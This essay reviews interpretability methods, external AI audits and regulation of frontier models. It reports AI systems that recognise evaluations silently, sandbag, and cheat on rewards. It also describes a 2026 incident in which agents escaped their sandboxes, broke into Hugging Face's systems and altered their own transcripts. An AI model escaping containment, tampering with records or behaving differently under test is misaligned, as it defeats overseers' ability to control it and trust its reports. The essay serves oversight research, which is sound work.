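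*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an Anthropic method that doesn't require researchers to guess what to look for. It uses two language models. The first turns a snapshot of the target model's inner activity into text, and the second tries to reconstruct the activity from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the text has to carry much of the information in the activity. In an example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the text showed that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit" before it had written the line.

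The researchers used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. They confirmed these findings with independent methods. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, reports that the decoded text described the task as an evaluation for 26% of the problems on one coding benchmark. Reading the model's answers would not have produced that figure. However, the figure does not show that the model behaved differently on those problems, and 26% recognition would weaken a statistical test only slightly.

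Agents given the method also did better than other agents at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without the model's training data. This removes one doubt about the four-team experiment, in which the winners had the training data as well as the parameters. It also suggests that inner-layer tools may in future do better than they did in AuditBench.

The method's training requires the text to be useful for reconstruction, but not to be true. The commentary notes that the decoded text can contain false claims and can change with the layer examined. A certifier could therefore receive incorrect evidence even when the applicant has followed the procedure exactly, a problem raised by one of Fresz and colleagues' interviewees. The commentary also warns against training models to produce harmless-looking text, since a model might learn to produce it without becoming any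 safer.

### How much access an auditor needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that outside auditors need access to a model's parameters and inner activity, and to the developer's documents, data and internal test results. With the parameters, auditors can calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to cause a failure, and can retrain the model to see whether dangerous abilities come back. They can do both without understanding what the inner layers compute. The paper therefore makes a much stronger case for access than for explanation, which is only one of the uses of access it considers.

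*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues more modestly that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit and that stronger access needs a justification. It lists, as one advantage of black-box access, a guarantee that the results match how the system would behave in practice. That guarantee would hold for a runway detector, which would not treat a certification flight differently from any other, but it doesn't hold for a model that can distinguish an audit from real use.

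In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes for something like a brain scan for AI models that would have a high chance of finding faults such as tendencies to deceive or seek power. Developers would run it before releasing their most capable models and again after trying to fix what it found. Amodei set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He thus expects explanations of inner layers to become part of the evidence for release, as well as a debugging tool.

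Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, disagreed the following month in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Nanda argues that current methods leave part of a network's activity unexplained, and that researchers cannot show that the unexplained part is harmless. If they look for deception and find none, they may have missed it. Nanda doesn't think black-box methods would be reliable against a very capable deceptive model either, and proposes combining several imperfect safeguards, including interpretability.

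That argument depends on the safeguards failing in different cases, as it did for the camera and the radio guidance. The audits give mixed evidence that they do. In the AuditBench cases described above, the best black-box tools found everything that the inner-layer tools found. The argument looks more promising for sandbagging, because imitating a weaker model hides the ability from tests but not necessarily from a probe.

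The evidence since then supports Nanda's view on reliability. None of these audits comes close to reliably finding an arbitrary hidden fault, with or without access to the model's inner layers. Both companies' research teams have also become less ambitious about explaining networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, announced a shift from reverse-engineering whole networks to solving particular safety problems and measuring the results. Nanda opened a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognising when it is being tested, which he presented as an example to follow.

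Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to mainly try to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, and now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The new priorities include monitoring models for misbehaviour they don't put into words and investigating the causes of incidents.

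Lindsey's reasons nevertheless support Amodei's view that inner access is needed. Developers have relied heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. As written reasoning becomes less informative, black-box evidence gets weaker, even if the tests are as good as before.

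Not all the monitors Lindsey wants require an explanation. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model is cheating to get a higher score. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result. But a probe like this is a classifier, and a certifier could measure how often it catches known cheating and raises false alarms without understanding why the signal is there. Like formal verification, it uses the inner layers without explaining them.

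### An investigation that relied on transcripts

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated computers while running a cybersecurity benchmark and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that the investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written, and that the words "activation" and "interpretability" appear nowhere in METR's 91-page report. METR couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

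The transcripts were not entirely trustworthy, because the agents had looked for ways to alter them. METR found successful alterations, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and couldn't rule out that it had missed better-hidden ones. A record of the agents' inner activity would have been a useful check on the transcripts, although the tools for interpreting such a record over a long task are still immature.

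OpenAI said that its current system for monitoring written reasoning, had it been running, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. If the company's judgment is right, a black-box safeguard would have been enough to prevent the incident, without access to the model's inner layers. Inner access mattered more for finding the cause. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke several times with Goodfire that summer, while staff were trying to understand the security breaches.

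### What outside assessors receive

Outside assessors have gradually received more access, though mostly not to models' inner layers. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI said it gave assessors early versions of models, some with fewer safeguards, and in some cases the models' written reasoning. OpenAI also reviewed and approved what the assessors published. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating developers provided their most capable internal models with unedited reasoning, along with a wide range of non-public information about how the developers used and monitored these models.

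The Hugging Face incident added to the pressure for more. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, whose authors include Casper, recommends that assessors work inside the companies continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. It recommends that they first cover the monitoring of agents, the security controls on agents, and the alignment of models, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. The first two areas concern the company's safeguards around a model, and Durand and colleagues similarly rely in part on the components around the network.

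OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors in November 2026. The table is based on the assessors' own announcements and on the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Assessor | What it will examine | Evidence it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Models, training checkpoints and data, test results, monitoring records |
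| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Answers sampled from checkpoints, training and test records, monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, their written reasoning, transcripts, safety case documents |
| Goodfire | Training runs, in order to monitor and debug them | The models' inner activity |

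Goodfire is the only one of the four organisations whose stated job is to analyse the models' inner activity. OpenAI says the main objective of this work is "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment", and the main audience is its own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. The organisations that assess OpenAI's safety claims rely mainly on behaviour and records. In this arrangement at least, explanation has the role that Durand and colleagues would give it. However, Goodfire will also publish findings, which outsiders could use to judge OpenAI's claims.

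Goodfire's independence is also open to question. The Information describes it as backed by Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, and reports that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. This would matter if a regulator had to take Goodfire's word for what an inner-layer analysis had found. It is no obstacle to debugging, because an engineer can test a suggestion.

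The other assessors also have restrictions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says that its six-week access is not comparable to an employee's, that OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information, and that it may not publish results about models used only inside the company, which are the models that behaved worst in July. Transluce accepts no payment for the work, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

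### What the laws require

No American state requires developers to explain a model's inner layers before releasing it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. They must also report critical safety incidents, including cases where a model deceives its developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The law doesn't specify how to look for such deception, so a developer could rely entirely on the model's behaviour and written reasoning.

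New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties to publish frameworks and report incidents. Illinois will also require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Of the three laws, Illinois's comes closest to aviation's practice of having someone else check the evidence. But an auditor can confirm without examining a model that a company followed its own framework, and the law appears to leave the choice of technical methods open.

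The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, though not the only one. Developers of the most capable models who follow it run state-of-the-art evaluations, use outside evaluators in many cases, and report to the EU's AI Office on why the remaining risk is acceptable. That report is the closest thing in these rules to a safety case. The code allows evaluators to use a model's inner activity when an evaluation needs it, but a developer can follow the code without explaining what any layer computes.

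The AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's information is insufficient or when it needs to investigate serious risks. The Commission can request access through the model's ordinary interface or by further technical means, including its source code. Like the assessors of high-risk systems, it can look inside the model, but the developer has no duty to have understood the model first. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and they would have the same tools as the auditors in these experiments, with the same unmeasured error rates.
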